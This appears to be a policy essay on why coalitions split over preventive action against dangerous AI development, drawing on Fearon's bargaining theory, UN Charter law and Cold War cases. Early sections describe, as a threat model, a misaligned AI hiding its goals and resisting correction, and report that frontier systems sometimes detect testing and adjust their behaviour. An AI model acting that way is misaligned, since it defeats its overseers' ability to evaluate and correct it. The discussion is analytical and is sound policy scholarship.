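# When Coalitions Split over Preventive Action against Dangerous AI Development

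## What preventive action against an AI programme would mean

Preventive action against an AI programme is any step a government takes to stop or slow someone else's development of artificial intelligence because it expects the result to become dangerous, even though no attack is under way or imminent. The programme may belong to a rival state, a private company or an ally. The steps range from demanding information, to refusing to sell computer chips, to bombing a data centre.

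A government considering preventive action against an AI programme usually cannot prove that the programme is dangerous, because the system it fears does not exist yet or exists only inside a laboratory that its officials cannot enter. It also needs a coalition, a group of states that act together on one matter with or without a treaty, because other states make the chips, host the air bases and hold votes in international bodies. Those states may look at the same evidence and conclude that the danger is smaller or further off, or that the proposed action would be worse than the danger. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the American research institute RAND, argues in a chapter on attacks against AI development that leaders' beliefs about advanced AI matter more for stability than the actual rate of progress (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race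 and International Security*). If so, shared intelligence will not be enough to hold a coalition together, and its members will also have to agree on how large the danger will be and how soon it will come.

### The technology, and how little of it outsiders see

Most of the worry is about systems more capable than those now on sale. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far better than people at nearly all of it. "Frontier AI" means the most capable models that exist at a given time, whether or not their makers have released them. "Compute" is the computing power that trains and runs these models, and the chips that supply it. Compute matters a great deal for prevention because it is physical. Frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips (Barnett and Scher, 2025, *AI Governance to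 Avoid Extinction*), and chips need factories, buildings and electricity.

These definitions are loose. The editors of the RAND volume did not ask their contributors to agree on a definition of AGI, and Mueller's includes a capacity for autonomous self-improvement that others leave out. Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, while Miles Brundage, in the same book, forecasts AI that can do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that a few writers think AGI has already arrived. A coalition that had agreed to act "before AGI" could therefore still disagree about whether AGI already existed.

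By late 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had become central to the engineering of new AI. Rendall and colleagues regard this as arguably the early stage of an "intelligence explosion", a cycle in which AI speeds up the making of better AI. Outsiders learn of progress late because the leading companies have not released their strongest models, so a foreign government has to judge the frontier from products that lag behind it. Even a model in public use is hard to gauge. Rendall and colleagues call existing assessments of AI capability imprecise and frequently off target, and note that frontier systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes adjust their behaviour. Analysts have no measure of AI capability comparable to a missile count. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), think that energy use, construction,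 supply chains and the activity of researchers would still reveal a superintelligence project. Those signs might show that a project exists, but they would show much less about what its models can do.

### Rival dominance and loss of control

A government can fear two quite different things from such a project, and which one it has in mind affects who will join it in preventive action.

One concern is that a rival gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other state or group of states could resist its holder. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) define this advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. Mueller lists the capabilities that AGI's advocates expect to produce such an advantage: offensive weapons and cyberattacks that other states could not stop, defences that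 could stop even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating an adversary's politics.

There are good reasons to doubt that any of this would amount to dominance over a nuclear power. James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to the RAND volume, argues that AGI could not give an attacker high confidence of destroying a well-prepared nuclear force in a single strike. The defender can use decoys, move its launchers unpredictably and cut its control systems off from outside networks, and the attacker cannot rehearse the real operation. Even with a perfect missile shield, the attacker would have to worry about smuggled bombs. Patell and Guest share this doubt, but add that foreign governments may fear a decisive advantage anyway, and that the fear might be enough to prompt an attack. Fearon also accepts that AGI could help an army take territory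 from a non-nuclear opponent, which leaves a state without nuclear weapons or a dependable nuclear ally much more exposed.

The other fear is that an AI system will take power from people, including those who built it, while pursuing goals they did not intend. Developers train a model by rewarding its behaviour, which reveals little about why it behaves that way, so many different goals could lie behind the same good behaviour. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and is not switched off. A sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals would therefore have reason to hide them and resist correction. Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that favours an international halt, treat this as the default result of building superintelligence soon and think it would likely end in human extinction. Many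 researchers are less sure. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that the danger is large or that there is none.

If the danger is that one state will gain a decisive advantage, the leading state has every reason to continue, its closest allies may expect its lead to protect them, and everyone else has cause for alarm. Whether a government joins an effort to stop the project will therefore depend heavily on whose project it is. Loss of control would harm the developer's own country along with the rest, so in principle it should allow a much wider coalition.

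States that share an interest in avoiding disaster may still disagree about whether superintelligence is dangerous. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), allows for this disagreement and calls for force to be available as a last resort even against states that "wrongly perceive" superintelligence as beneficial. A government that trusts its own engineers would struggle to tell such an intervention from an attack by a competitor that was losing the race.

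The two fears also call for different remedies. A state worried about dominance can try to catch up. Mueller suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting American companies reach AGI first and using espionage to obtain their results. Catching up probably makes loss of control more likely, since racing encourages developers to cut corners on safety. Halting only the rival's programme would address the fear of dominance, but coalition members would have to stop their own laboratories too to address the fear of losing control, and some may have joined precisely to keep theirs running.

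### The measures, and what partners must supply

Mueller uses "preventive attack" only for armed force and related means such as cyberattacks, as opposed to the tools of normal peaceful competition. The broader term "preventive action" also covers milder measures, which states are likely to try first.

The mildest preventive action is a demand for information: test results, notice of large training runs, or access for inspectors. Partners mostly need to vote for it and agree on a common set of questions, but they must also be willing to answer those questions about their own companies. The United Nations Charter allows the Security Council to investigate any situation that could lead to international friction. A party to a dispute must abstain from votes of this kind, so on paper an accused state could not veto an inquiry into its own conduct, though it could still turn the inspectors away.

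The next measure is export controls, under which a government forbids the sale of chips or chipmaking machines to the programme it fears. Every important supplier has to take part, because one that keeps selling can replace much of the lost supply. According to Rendall and colleagues, a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so the United States cannot run such a policy from its own territory alone. The partners also lose sales, while the benefit, if any, is that a danger never appears.

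Sanctions go further and aim to hurt the target's wider economy. The measures listed in the UN Charter include cutting trade, transport and communications and breaking off diplomatic relations. Partners that impose sanctions lose business, some more than others. Article 50 of the Charter gives any state with special economic problems caused by the Security Council's measures the right to consult the Council about them.

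In covert sabotage, a government secretly damages or disrupts the programme, for instance through a cyberattack. This is more severe than sanctions but may need fewer partners. The government wants those partners to share intelligence about the target, perhaps provide some technical help, and keep the operation secret. Allies who would have objected may not learn of it until something goes wrong, and then share the consequences of a decision they had no part in. Mueller notes that attacks small enough to hide are hard to deter by threatening retaliation, but that their small size may also limit their effects.

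Military strikes are the most severe measure and need the most visible help: bases, permission to cross airspace, intelligence on targets, and protection against retaliation. A partner can grant some of this and refuse the rest. Just Security's *The United Kingdom's Use of Force Against Iran* (2026) records that when the United States and Israel struck Iran on 28 February 2026, the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, denied that Britain had played any role. On 1 March Britain agreed to let American forces use its bases, but only for "specific and limited defensive action", as Just Security quotes it, against missile sites involved in Iran's own strikes. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026), published that month, suggests by its title that this limit would be hard to maintain.

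Preventive action would be much riskier against a leading AI power. China and the United States are both nuclear-armed, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". They do not rule it out, since the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and clear evidence of an intelligence explosion might change a government's decision. The American AI industry is also so large and spread out that, in Mueller's judgement, crippling it with bombs or missiles would take far more than a few low-casualty strikes. An ally that lent an airfield for such a campaign would share the risk of retaliation.

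### Preventive, pre-emptive and lawful

A state takes preventive action against a danger it expects later, and pre-emptive action against an attack it believes is imminent. According to a note by Mueller that Kreps and colleagues include, a pre-emptive war may be legal but a merely preventive one usually is not, so governments have a motive to describe preventive action as pre-emptive.

The basic rule, Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, requires member states to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. Because the rule covers threats, a public warning that a data centre will be bombed could itself break it. Refusing to sell chips is not armed force, and the Charter classes economic measures separately. Sabotage is harder to classify because the Charter has no provision on cyberattacks, and a lawyer would want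 to know how much damage an attack had done.

There are two main exceptions. Article 51 preserves the right of individual and collective self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a state that uses the right must report to the Security Council at once. Collective self-defence means that other states may help the victim. A United Nations record of practice under Article 51 notes a lack of agreement among states on the right's nature, scope and limits. Some read the article literally, while others hold that an older customary right survives alongside it and allows a state to strike before an attack lands.

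The usual test for that older right comes from an incident in 1837, when a force from British-ruled Canada crossed into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamboat carrying supplies to Canadian rebels. Britain called this self-defence. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, replied in an 1841 letter that the need to act has to be immediate and overwhelming, "leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". According to Kearley's *Raising the Caroline*, lawyers now commonly treat this letter as the source of the general rule.

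An AI project under construction fits this test badly. No attack has a date, and the government proposing to strike may have been deliberating for months. It could argue that its last chance to stop the project is about to pass even if the harm is not imminent, but Webster's wording gives that argument little support. Weak evidence makes its position worse. In *America's Airstrikes on Iran*, law professor Sascha-Dominik Bachmann wrote that if the intelligence about an imminent nuclear attack was wrong, the American strikes became preventive self-defence, which is illegal. Bachmann added that Washington had argued preventive self-defence without success over Iraq in 2003. The same bombing can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on facts that a partner may be unable to check when it is asked for help.

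The other exception is authorisation by the Security Council, which does not require an imminent attack. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, the Council may declare a threat to the peace, order sanctions under Article 41 and, if it judges these inadequate, authorise force under Article 42. Each decision needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States. A party to the dispute may vote on these measures, although it must abstain from a vote on investigating the dispute. The United States and China, which lead AI development, can therefore each block action against their own programmes. This route is open mainly against states that have neither a veto nor the protection of a state that does.

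In 2004 a high-level United Nations panel proposed five tests for the Security Council to apply before authorising force: a serious and sufficiently clear threat, a proper purpose, the exhaustion of other options, proportionate means, and a reasonable chance of success without making matters worse. The panel also urged the Council to consider early action against "urgent but non-imminent" threats, such as terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.N. Addresses Global Security Issues*. A dangerous AI project might be one such threat. It would be hard to show that the threat was serious and sufficiently clear with evidence that outsiders cannot verify. Any coalition led by a country with its own frontier laboratories would also have difficulty showing a proper purpose, because stopping a competitor would put those laboratories further ahead, whatever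 the motive.

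## Why states act early and why their partners disagree

A government that fears a rival's programme could offer the rival something in return for stopping it, instead of attacking. The rival has a reason to consider the offer, because it wants to avoid an attack. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why such deals fail. His answer explains why a state might act early against a danger it only expects. Coalitions face a further difficulty, because their members can accept the same argument and still disagree about whether to act on it now.

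### The deal that should prevent a war

Fearon imagines two sides dividing $100. If they cannot agree they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each side, which is half of $100 minus the $20 cost. Both sides do better than fighting if each gets more than $30, so they can choose any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. Fearon calls these deals the bargaining range. If a state would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost it a share a of the prize and its opponent a share b, the range for that state's share runs from p − a to p + b. A range exists whenever fighting is costly, as long as neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake and they can divide the prize or make side payments.

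Fearon finds two good explanations for why sensible governments fail to reach a settlement that both would prefer to war. The first is that each side has private information about its own forces and resolve, and can gain by exaggerating them. Suppose two states are dividing $100. If both are certain of victory and each values a war at $80, no split will satisfy them. Talking may not resolve this, because a weak state has good reason to make the same claims as a strong one.

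The other explanation is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to exploit its strength later. No court or police force stands above states to hold them to their word. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that this problem also explains why deals fail in disputes over things that nobody can divide, which Fearon had treated separately. Two states that want the same holy city could avoid the damage of war by drawing lots for it, with odds that match their chances of winning a war. But the loser could refuse to hand the city over.

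### When the rival is growing stronger

A small example shows how a commitment problem can make an early attack rational. The numbers in this example and the rest of the section are invented for illustration.

Two states share a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A war destroys 10% of the prize from then on, and the winner keeps what is left. The declining state would win 80% of the time if it fought now, but its chance will fall to p in the next period because its rival is rising.

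If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.44. The rising state can try to prevent this by conceding the entire prize for the first period, which is worth 1. But in the second period it needs to concede only what the declining state could then get by fighting, which is 0.9p. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9p to the declining state, which does better to attack if p is below about 0.49.

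Suppose p will be 0.3. The declining state then attacks, because peace would give it at most 1.27 and war now would give it 1.44. Yet both states would prefer a deal that gave the declining state the whole prize now and half of it later. The declining state would receive 1.5, and the rising state would receive 0.5 instead of the 0.36 it would get from war now. The deal fails because both states know that in the second period the rising state could offer 0.27 instead of the promised 0.5, and its weakened opponent would have to accept.

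This version follows Fearon in letting the rising state set the later terms. In Powell's version, the declining state makes the offers, so it can give its rival only what the rival would get by fighting and keep the gains from avoiding war for itself. The most it can get from peace rises to 1.1 + 0.9p, and it attacks only if p will be below about 0.38. A state that expects to keep some say over the later peace can therefore tolerate a steeper decline.

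Powell also gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown: power must shift in a single period by more than war would waste. Here war would waste 0.2 over the two periods. The rising state can expect 0.36 from a war now and 0.9(1 − p) from a war later, so the gain from waiting exceeds 0.2 when p is below 0.38. A gradual shift of the same total size might never meet the condition, because the rising state could keep compensating the other state during the shift. An intelligence explosion causes alarm because it might compress a large shift into a short time.

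How much a war would destroy matters just as much. If it destroyed 30% of the prize instead of 10%, the declining state would attack only if p were going to fall below about 0.17 (again with the rising state setting the later terms). At 40% it would never attack, however steep the decline, because a war now would be worth 0.96, less than the 1 it would get from one period of complete concessions. The destruction from a war between two nuclear powers would presumably be in this higher range.

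Fearon concludes from the model that a declining state may attack even if it does not expect to be invaded, because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. In 1914 German and Austrian leaders worried about the growth of Russian power. Even if Russia never attacked, a stronger Russia could have pressed harder in the Balkans and endangered Austria-Hungary from within. Clearly, no one could have enforced a Russian promise of restraint, so there was little point in making one. Better diplomacy may not cure this kind of distrust, because it does not come from misreading the other side's intentions.

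The one way out is for a rising state to give up or share some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon points to the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let others make matching gains. This works only if the rising state can reliably transfer the source of its power, or limit it in a way that others can see.

### Acting on a suspicion

The argument so far assumes that both states know exactly how far power will shift and when. A government facing a secret weapons programme knows neither. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) observe that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a state chooses to make, rather than from economic growth. They argue that if everyone could see the decision to invest, there would be peace, because the state would know that investing would lead to a preventive war and so would not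 invest. If a state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to finish it and present others with the result. Its adversaries can anticipate this, and may strike without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

Such an attack can be rational even if it rests on a factual mistake, and this affects how partners judge it afterwards. A government that found nothing at the site it bombed may still have made a reasonable decision given what it knew. That is unlikely to reassure its allies much, since they now share the embarrassment.

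The timing of a strike also depends on how much a state can see of its rival's programme. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a state that has imperfect intelligence about a rival's nuclear programme. If the two sides have no deal, the state waits until the bomb seems close and then attacks. The programme may succeed before the state notices, or the state may attack a programme that was further from success than it looked.

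Governments are more likely to attack preventively when they think a rival's nuclear program is close to success, but even then they usually hold back. *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, in Chicago Policy Review, reports that preventive attacks occurred in about 6% of peacetime cases where estimates put success less than four years away, against 1.9% where it was further off. Governments were also more than fourteen times more likely to seriously consider an attack in the near cases. A short estimated timeline therefore increases the likelihood that governments will consider force more than the likelihood that they will use it.

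Bas and Coe find that better monitoring can encourage proliferation. An observer with good intelligence can tell when a programme has made little progress, and may then relax. That gives the programme time to succeed before anyone looks again.

Waiting poses a particular problem for a coalition, because the state monitoring a programme has its strongest case for action when the programme looks nearly complete, which is also when it has the least time to persuade doubtful partners. Timing also affects negotiation. In separate work on nonproliferation deals, Bas and Coe find that agreements are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or when observers think it is close to success, and unlikely in between. A late deal has to be more generous, so if the state developing the programme expects one, it may refuse an early offer and keep building.

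### The belief threshold

A potential partner has to decide whether the danger is likely enough to justify its own costs. A simple rule captures the decision. Let q be the probability that the danger is real, s the chance that the action would stop it, L the loss to this state if nobody does anything, and C the cost to this state of taking part, including any retaliation. The state gains by acting if

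q × s × L > C.

Dividing both sides by s × L gives the state's belief threshold, C ÷ (s × L). This is how probable the state must think the danger is before acting early is worthwhile for it.

In a simple example, three states are considering a joint strike with an even chance of success. The leader would lose 100 if the danger came about and 10 by acting. An exposed partner would also lose 100 if the danger came about, but it would lose 30 by acting because it lies within range of the target's missiles. A distant partner would lose 10 by acting, like the leader, but only 40 if the danger came about.

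| State | Loss (L) | Cost (C) | Threshold if all act (s = 0.5) | Threshold if it acts alone (s = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 100 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Exposed partner | 100 | 30 | 0.6 | never acts |
| Distant partner | 40 | 10 | 0.5 | never acts |

Suppose all three put the probability of danger at 0.4. They agree on the intelligence, but only the leader wants to act. If losing its partners cuts the chance of success to 0.2, the leader's threshold rises to 0.5, above the 0.4 estimate, so the partners' refusal in effect prevents the strike.

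When the leader has partners, it would be justified by its own standards in acting on a danger that had only a 0.2 probability of being real. This will look reckless to the exposed partner, which needs a probability of 0.6.

The rule also shows what, besides new evidence, might change a partner's mind. Suppose the units are money and either partner's help is enough to keep the chance of success at 0.5. The distant partner expects a benefit of 8 from joining, at a cost of 10, so a payment of a little over 2 would persuade it to join. The leader expects to gain 10 from the joint strike and can easily afford that. The exposed partner falls short by 10, and covering that would take the leader's entire gain. Missile defences or a promise of protection might work better than a payment, if they actually lowered the partner's costs.

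States that agree about the danger can also disagree about when to act. Suppose a year of inspections would establish for certain whether the danger is real, but the chance of successful action would fall from 0.5 to 0.3 in that time. The leader wants to act now because it expects a net gain of 10, compared with 8 from waiting. The distant partner expects to lose 2 by acting now and gain 0.8 by waiting, so it asks for more inspections. The leader may suspect the partner of stalling, but the partner prefers to wait because it has less at stake.

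### The same report, read by different allies

Allies seldom start with the same estimate of the danger, so the same evidence can leave them on different sides of a decision. An intelligence report might be four times as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it is not. After reading it, a government that had put the danger at 10% should raise its estimate to 31%, and one that had put it at 40% should raise its estimate to 73%. (Expressed as odds and multiplied by four, 1 to 9 becomes 4 to 9, and 2 to 3 becomes 8 to 3.) If both governments have a threshold of 50% for acting, the report persuades only the second to act, although both have read it correctly.

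A second report of equal strength would raise the sceptical government's estimate to 64%, past its threshold, but only if the two reports were independent, which they would not be if they came from two agencies that relied on the same defector.

Partners may also discount an ally's warnings. Fearon's point about private information concerned opponents, but an ally that wants others to join it also has a reason to exaggerate. If the partners think it would report danger fairly readily even when there was none, its report might be only twice as likely when there is danger as when there isn't. The sceptic's estimate of the probability of danger would then rise from 10% to just 18%. Releasing the raw intelligence would help, though it might expose the source.

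Fearon grants that analysts may reach different conclusions from the same facts because the world is complicated, and suggests that this may be a more important source of disagreement about military strength than secrets are. On a stricter view of rationality, such disagreement should not last. Fearon cites the game theorist John Harsanyi for the principle that two rational agents with the same information should hold the same beliefs. If allies still disagreed, at least one would have to be withholding information. AI has no equivalent of a missile count that could settle the matter, and Rendall and colleagues expect different parties to reach different conclusions about its effect on the balance of power.

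### Entrapment, abandonment and free riding

An ally also has to think about the alliance itself. *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) describes two dangers a state faces when deciding whether to support an ally. It can be dragged into the other state's war (entrapment) or left alone in its own (abandonment). Firm support makes entrapment more likely, but a state that keeps its distance may not get help when it needs it.

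Both fears fit into the threshold rule. Entrapment is part of C, which already includes retaliation. The fear of abandonment lowers the threshold, because refusing would also bring a loss. If the distant partner believed it would lose 4 in protection by refusing, its threshold would drop from 0.5 to 0.3, and it would join at a shared estimate of 0.4. Its membership would then be weak evidence of how dangerous it thought the target was, so the number of states in a coalition may be a poor measure of how convincing the intelligence was.

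Formal treaties only partly settle whether allies must support preventive action. Rubin's *High, Dry and Allied* defines an ally's collective defence duty as its formal obligation to defend a partner that suffers an armed attack. By that definition, a state that declines to join a preventive strike has not broken this duty, because nobody has attacked its ally yet. The question is harder if the target retaliates, because the state that declined may then face a demand to join the fighting.

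RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reports that scholars have found no case in which an American commitment emboldened an ally to take risks and the United States then fought for it. But worries about reputation, or a readiness to adopt allies' interests as its own, contributed to American involvement in Korea, Vietnam and Libya. The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict* notes that great powers protect themselves with loopholes in treaties, limits on military aid and the ability to walk away. This record on entrapment should reassure Washington more than its allies, because a small state that hosts a great power's bases has fewer of these protections and RAND's finding did not cover such states.

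Perhaps for this reason, patrons should not expect much help from their allies. In work discussed by ISSF, a forum for reviews of security scholarship, Ronald Krebs and Jennifer Spindel argue that most allies will not offer substantial political or material support for their patrons' military interventions.

Some partners stay out because they expect others to do the work. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, treat defence as a collective good: if an alliance deters an enemy, every member benefits whether or not it paid. In their example, Big Atlantis values defence more than its ally, Little Atlantis, and buys more of it. Once Big Atlantis has bought more than Little Atlantis would have bought alone, Little Atlantis has no reason to buy any. Larger allies therefore pay a disproportionate share, and the alliance buys less defence than would serve its members'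 common interest. Olson and Zeckhauser tested this on NATO and found that members with larger economies did spend a larger percentage of their resources on defence.

The threshold rule needs a small correction to allow for this, because a partner should count only what its own participation adds to the chance of success. Suppose the distant partner is 90% sure of the danger, but others are already acting and its help would raise the chance of success only from 0.45 to 0.5. Its benefit from joining is 0.9 × 0.05 × 40 = 1.8, far below its cost of 10. If instead the action would be certain to fail without it, because it makes a component nobody else can supply, the benefit is 0.9 × 0.5 × 40 = 18 and it should join. States that control a bottleneck, as some do in the chip industry, cannot free-ride so easily.

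Olson and Zeckhauser add that, without special arrangements for sharing costs, under-provision gets worse as allies become more united in purpose. If Little Atlantis fully trusts Big Atlantis to defend the interests they share, it can leave the job to Big Atlantis. Convincing allies of the danger may therefore do little to raise their contributions, and moral appeals are likely to cause resentment. The economists suggest that each member pay a fixed percentage of the cost of any additional forces, so that each gets more defence for every unit it spends.

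### Why doubtful states want a Security Council vote

Hesitant governments often ask for approval from the United Nations Security Council, even when they have no great respect for it as a judge. *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize* (Voeten 2005) explains this by arguing that governments and citizens generally look to the Council for political reassurance about the consequences of an intervention, rather than for an independent ruling on whether it is right.

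A Council vote does little to change q, because the Council has no satellites of its own and its members have mostly seen the same intelligence. Approval can change C, because it signals that the great powers will not punish the operation, and it may change s, because more states will help. If approval halved the exposed partner's cost from 30 to 15, its threshold would fall from 0.6 to 0.3, and it would join at an estimate of 0.4, which was previously too low. A failed attempt to win approval could have the opposite effect, by showing a nervous government that powerful states expect trouble or intend to cause it.

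### Objections

An obvious objection to Fearon's theory is that it explains too much. States always have secrets, and no world government has ever enforced their promises, yet most states are at peace most of the time. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is close to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Fearon had anticipated and accepted part of this criticism, but replied that the models at least identify what varies from case to case, such as the size of a power shift and the losses from fighting. That seems right, but it is a modest defence. A government can use the theory to identify dangerous situations, though not to predict which of them will end in war.

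The assumption that states behave like single, rational people is also doubtful. Fearon sets aside cases where leaders enjoy the gains of war while others bear the costs, though he calls them very important in practice. Leaders also may not update their beliefs the way the arithmetic assumes. Fearon knew of no clear case in a crisis where leaders took an opponent's refusal to back down as evidence that they were less likely to win a war, though they often revised their view of its resolve. If leaders neglect evidence about their chances of winning, we should not expect them to revise their beliefs by multiplying odds by four. The threshold rule is better for sorting the reasons allies disagree than for predicting what any of them will do.

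The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The political scientist Jack Levy, whom Fearon cites, holds that preventive motives are seldom enough to cause a war by themselves. Both can be right if fear of decline usually combines with some other quarrel. Fearon reads 1914 this way, arguing that fear of decline made Berlin more willing to risk war without making war certain.

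Counting only wars also misses smaller attacks. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann identifies more than ten military strikes on nuclear programmes, some of them against facilities under international safeguards. It is debatable how far these strikes were preventive choices, since a government already at war faces few added consequences for bombing one more site. Bas and Coe left wartime out of their model for that reason.

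The threat of preventive war may partly explain why it is rare. If Debs and Monteiro are correct, a state that expects detection and attack will not start arming, so no war will occur. But this makes the theory hard to refute, since peace would support it as much as war would. Bas and Coe's figures are more helpful because they cover programmes that did go ahead, and even when success seemed near, the rate of attack was only about one in seventeen. Most governments with a motive for preventive war have found some reason not to fight one. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) reaches a similar judgement about AGI, rating the probability of war as low in absolute terms but higher for a war to preserve a monopoly than for a war to prevent one.

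## Two strikes planned and not made: China in 1964 and North Korea in 1994

The United States drew up plans to attack China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994, but did not carry them out. In both cases American officials were unsure how far the programme had advanced. They also wanted Soviet cooperation against China and South Korean backing against North Korea, but got neither. It is hard to say how much these refusals mattered, because American leaders had other reasons to hesitate.

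### Kennedy's approach to Moscow

Mao Zedong decided in January 1955 to make China a nuclear power. The Soviet Union helped at first, but the aid agreement began to break down in 1959 and China continued alone, in great secrecy. Burr and Richelson (2000) used declassified records in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* to reconstruct what the Kennedy and Johnson administrations knew about the programme and what they considered doing about it.

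Satellites and U-2 spy planes photographed the main sites, but in July 1963 the American intelligence agencies admitted that they could not judge the state of the Chinese programme with much confidence. Analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, as the other nuclear powers' first bombs had, and they mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. China was instead preparing to enrich uranium at Lanzhou, in a plant that American officials thought was too small for the job.

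President Kennedy was far more alarmed than this evidence warranted. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be intolerable and wanted to be ready to act unless the Chinese gave up. The military was more doubtful. General Curtis LeMay, passing on a study by the Joint Chiefs of Staff that April, called overt force "unrealistic", partly because a China that signed a test ban under duress might not keep to it. The Chiefs also warned that an American attack could bring retaliation and would be hard to justify abroad. They thought Soviet cooperation would improve the odds considerably and might determine whether China escalated or quickly gave in, but they did not expect Moscow to be interested.

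The Soviets would also have wanted a concession in return for cooperating. When Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in May 1963, Dobrynin complained about the multilateral force, a planned NATO missile fleet that would give West Germany a role in decisions on using nuclear weapons. Arthur Barber, a Pentagon official, proposed a series of joint steps, starting with political persuasion and ending with American and Soviet aircraft bombing Chinese installations together, but he concluded that the Soviets would never join in unless Washington dropped or greatly changed the planned force. Kennedy was willing to consider this trade, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected that the allies were too deeply involved in the force for the United States to give it up.

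The talk at the White House was sometimes wilder than this. The diary of Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, mentions an "accidental drop" on Chinese nuclear facilities in its account of a White House meeting on 21 June. The State Department's published history leaves the passage out, according to the National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014). (The Archive is a research group in Washington that publishes declassified records.)

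In July Kennedy sent Averell Harriman, a veteran diplomat, to Moscow to negotiate the test ban treaty. He told Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would be willing "either to take Soviet action or to accept U.S. action" to limit or prevent China's nuclear development. Historians disagree about whether "action" meant bombing. Khrushchev was not interested. He rejected Harriman's view that a nuclear China could threaten the Soviet Union, and said that the bomb would make the Chinese "more restrained", because countries without nuclear weapons always shouted loudest.

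Khrushchev may not have been as calm as he sounded. A Chinese delegation led by Deng Xiaoping had just broken off bitter talks in Moscow, and Burr and Richelson think he could not risk discussing action against another communist state with the Americans. A leak would have hurt Soviet standing in the world communist movement. Harriman therefore came home with a refusal, not knowing whether Khrushchev really thought the danger was small.

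Kennedy did have one willing partner. Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, Chiang Kai-shek, came to Washington in September 1963 and proposed commando raids on the nuclear sites, with American transport and technical help. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou without being shot down. The two sides agreed to form a planning group, though its work remains secret. Taiwan's rulers still hoped to reconquer the mainland, so their enthusiasm was poor evidence of how dangerous a Chinese bomb would be. Bundy worried that some of their schemes could start a major war or drive China back into alliance with Moscow.

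### Would the bomb change anything?

Kennedy and his advisers had discussed all this without a thorough analysis of what China would do with a bomb. Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's Policy Planning Council, supplied one in 1963. He argued that China would be most unlikely to use the bomb first unless the mainland was under serious attack, because American nuclear weapons could hit China while Chinese weapons could not hit the United States. *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (*The Diplomat*, 2017) quotes the study as saying that even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not "eliminate this basic asymmetry". Johnson expected the bomb's main effects to be political. Nervous neighbours might try to accommodate Beijing, which the United States could counter by reassuring them.

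Other parts of the government made much darker forecasts. The Irish Times' *Military action to curb China's power debated* quotes a Pentagon office warning that Americans would have to think of "a possible 100 million deaths" whenever a serious conflict with China threatened. The intelligence agencies' forecast was somewhere in between. They predicted that China would not take much greater military risks but would probably become more assertive. The State Department's acting intelligence chief added a footnote saying that these two conclusions appeared to contradict each other.

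In April 1964 Johnson finished a second study, on ways to attack. American bombers would need very many sorties to destroy the plants completely. A team of 100 Taiwanese saboteurs could do great damage to one plant, but others might need attacking at almost the same moment. Nobody could be sure that the photographs had revealed every target. Success would delay China's programme by perhaps four or five years, after which the Chinese would probably have rebuilt underground behind stronger air defences. Johnson saw a large benefit in removing India's and Japan's most immediate reason to build their own bombs, but he still concluded that the Chinese threat did not justify high military risks or serious political damage. Walt Rostow, who headed the council, sent the paper to Bundy that month and described it as the broad consensus of the State Department, Pentagon and CIA officials who had discussed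 it (Rostow (1964), in *The Bases for Direct Action Against Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities*).

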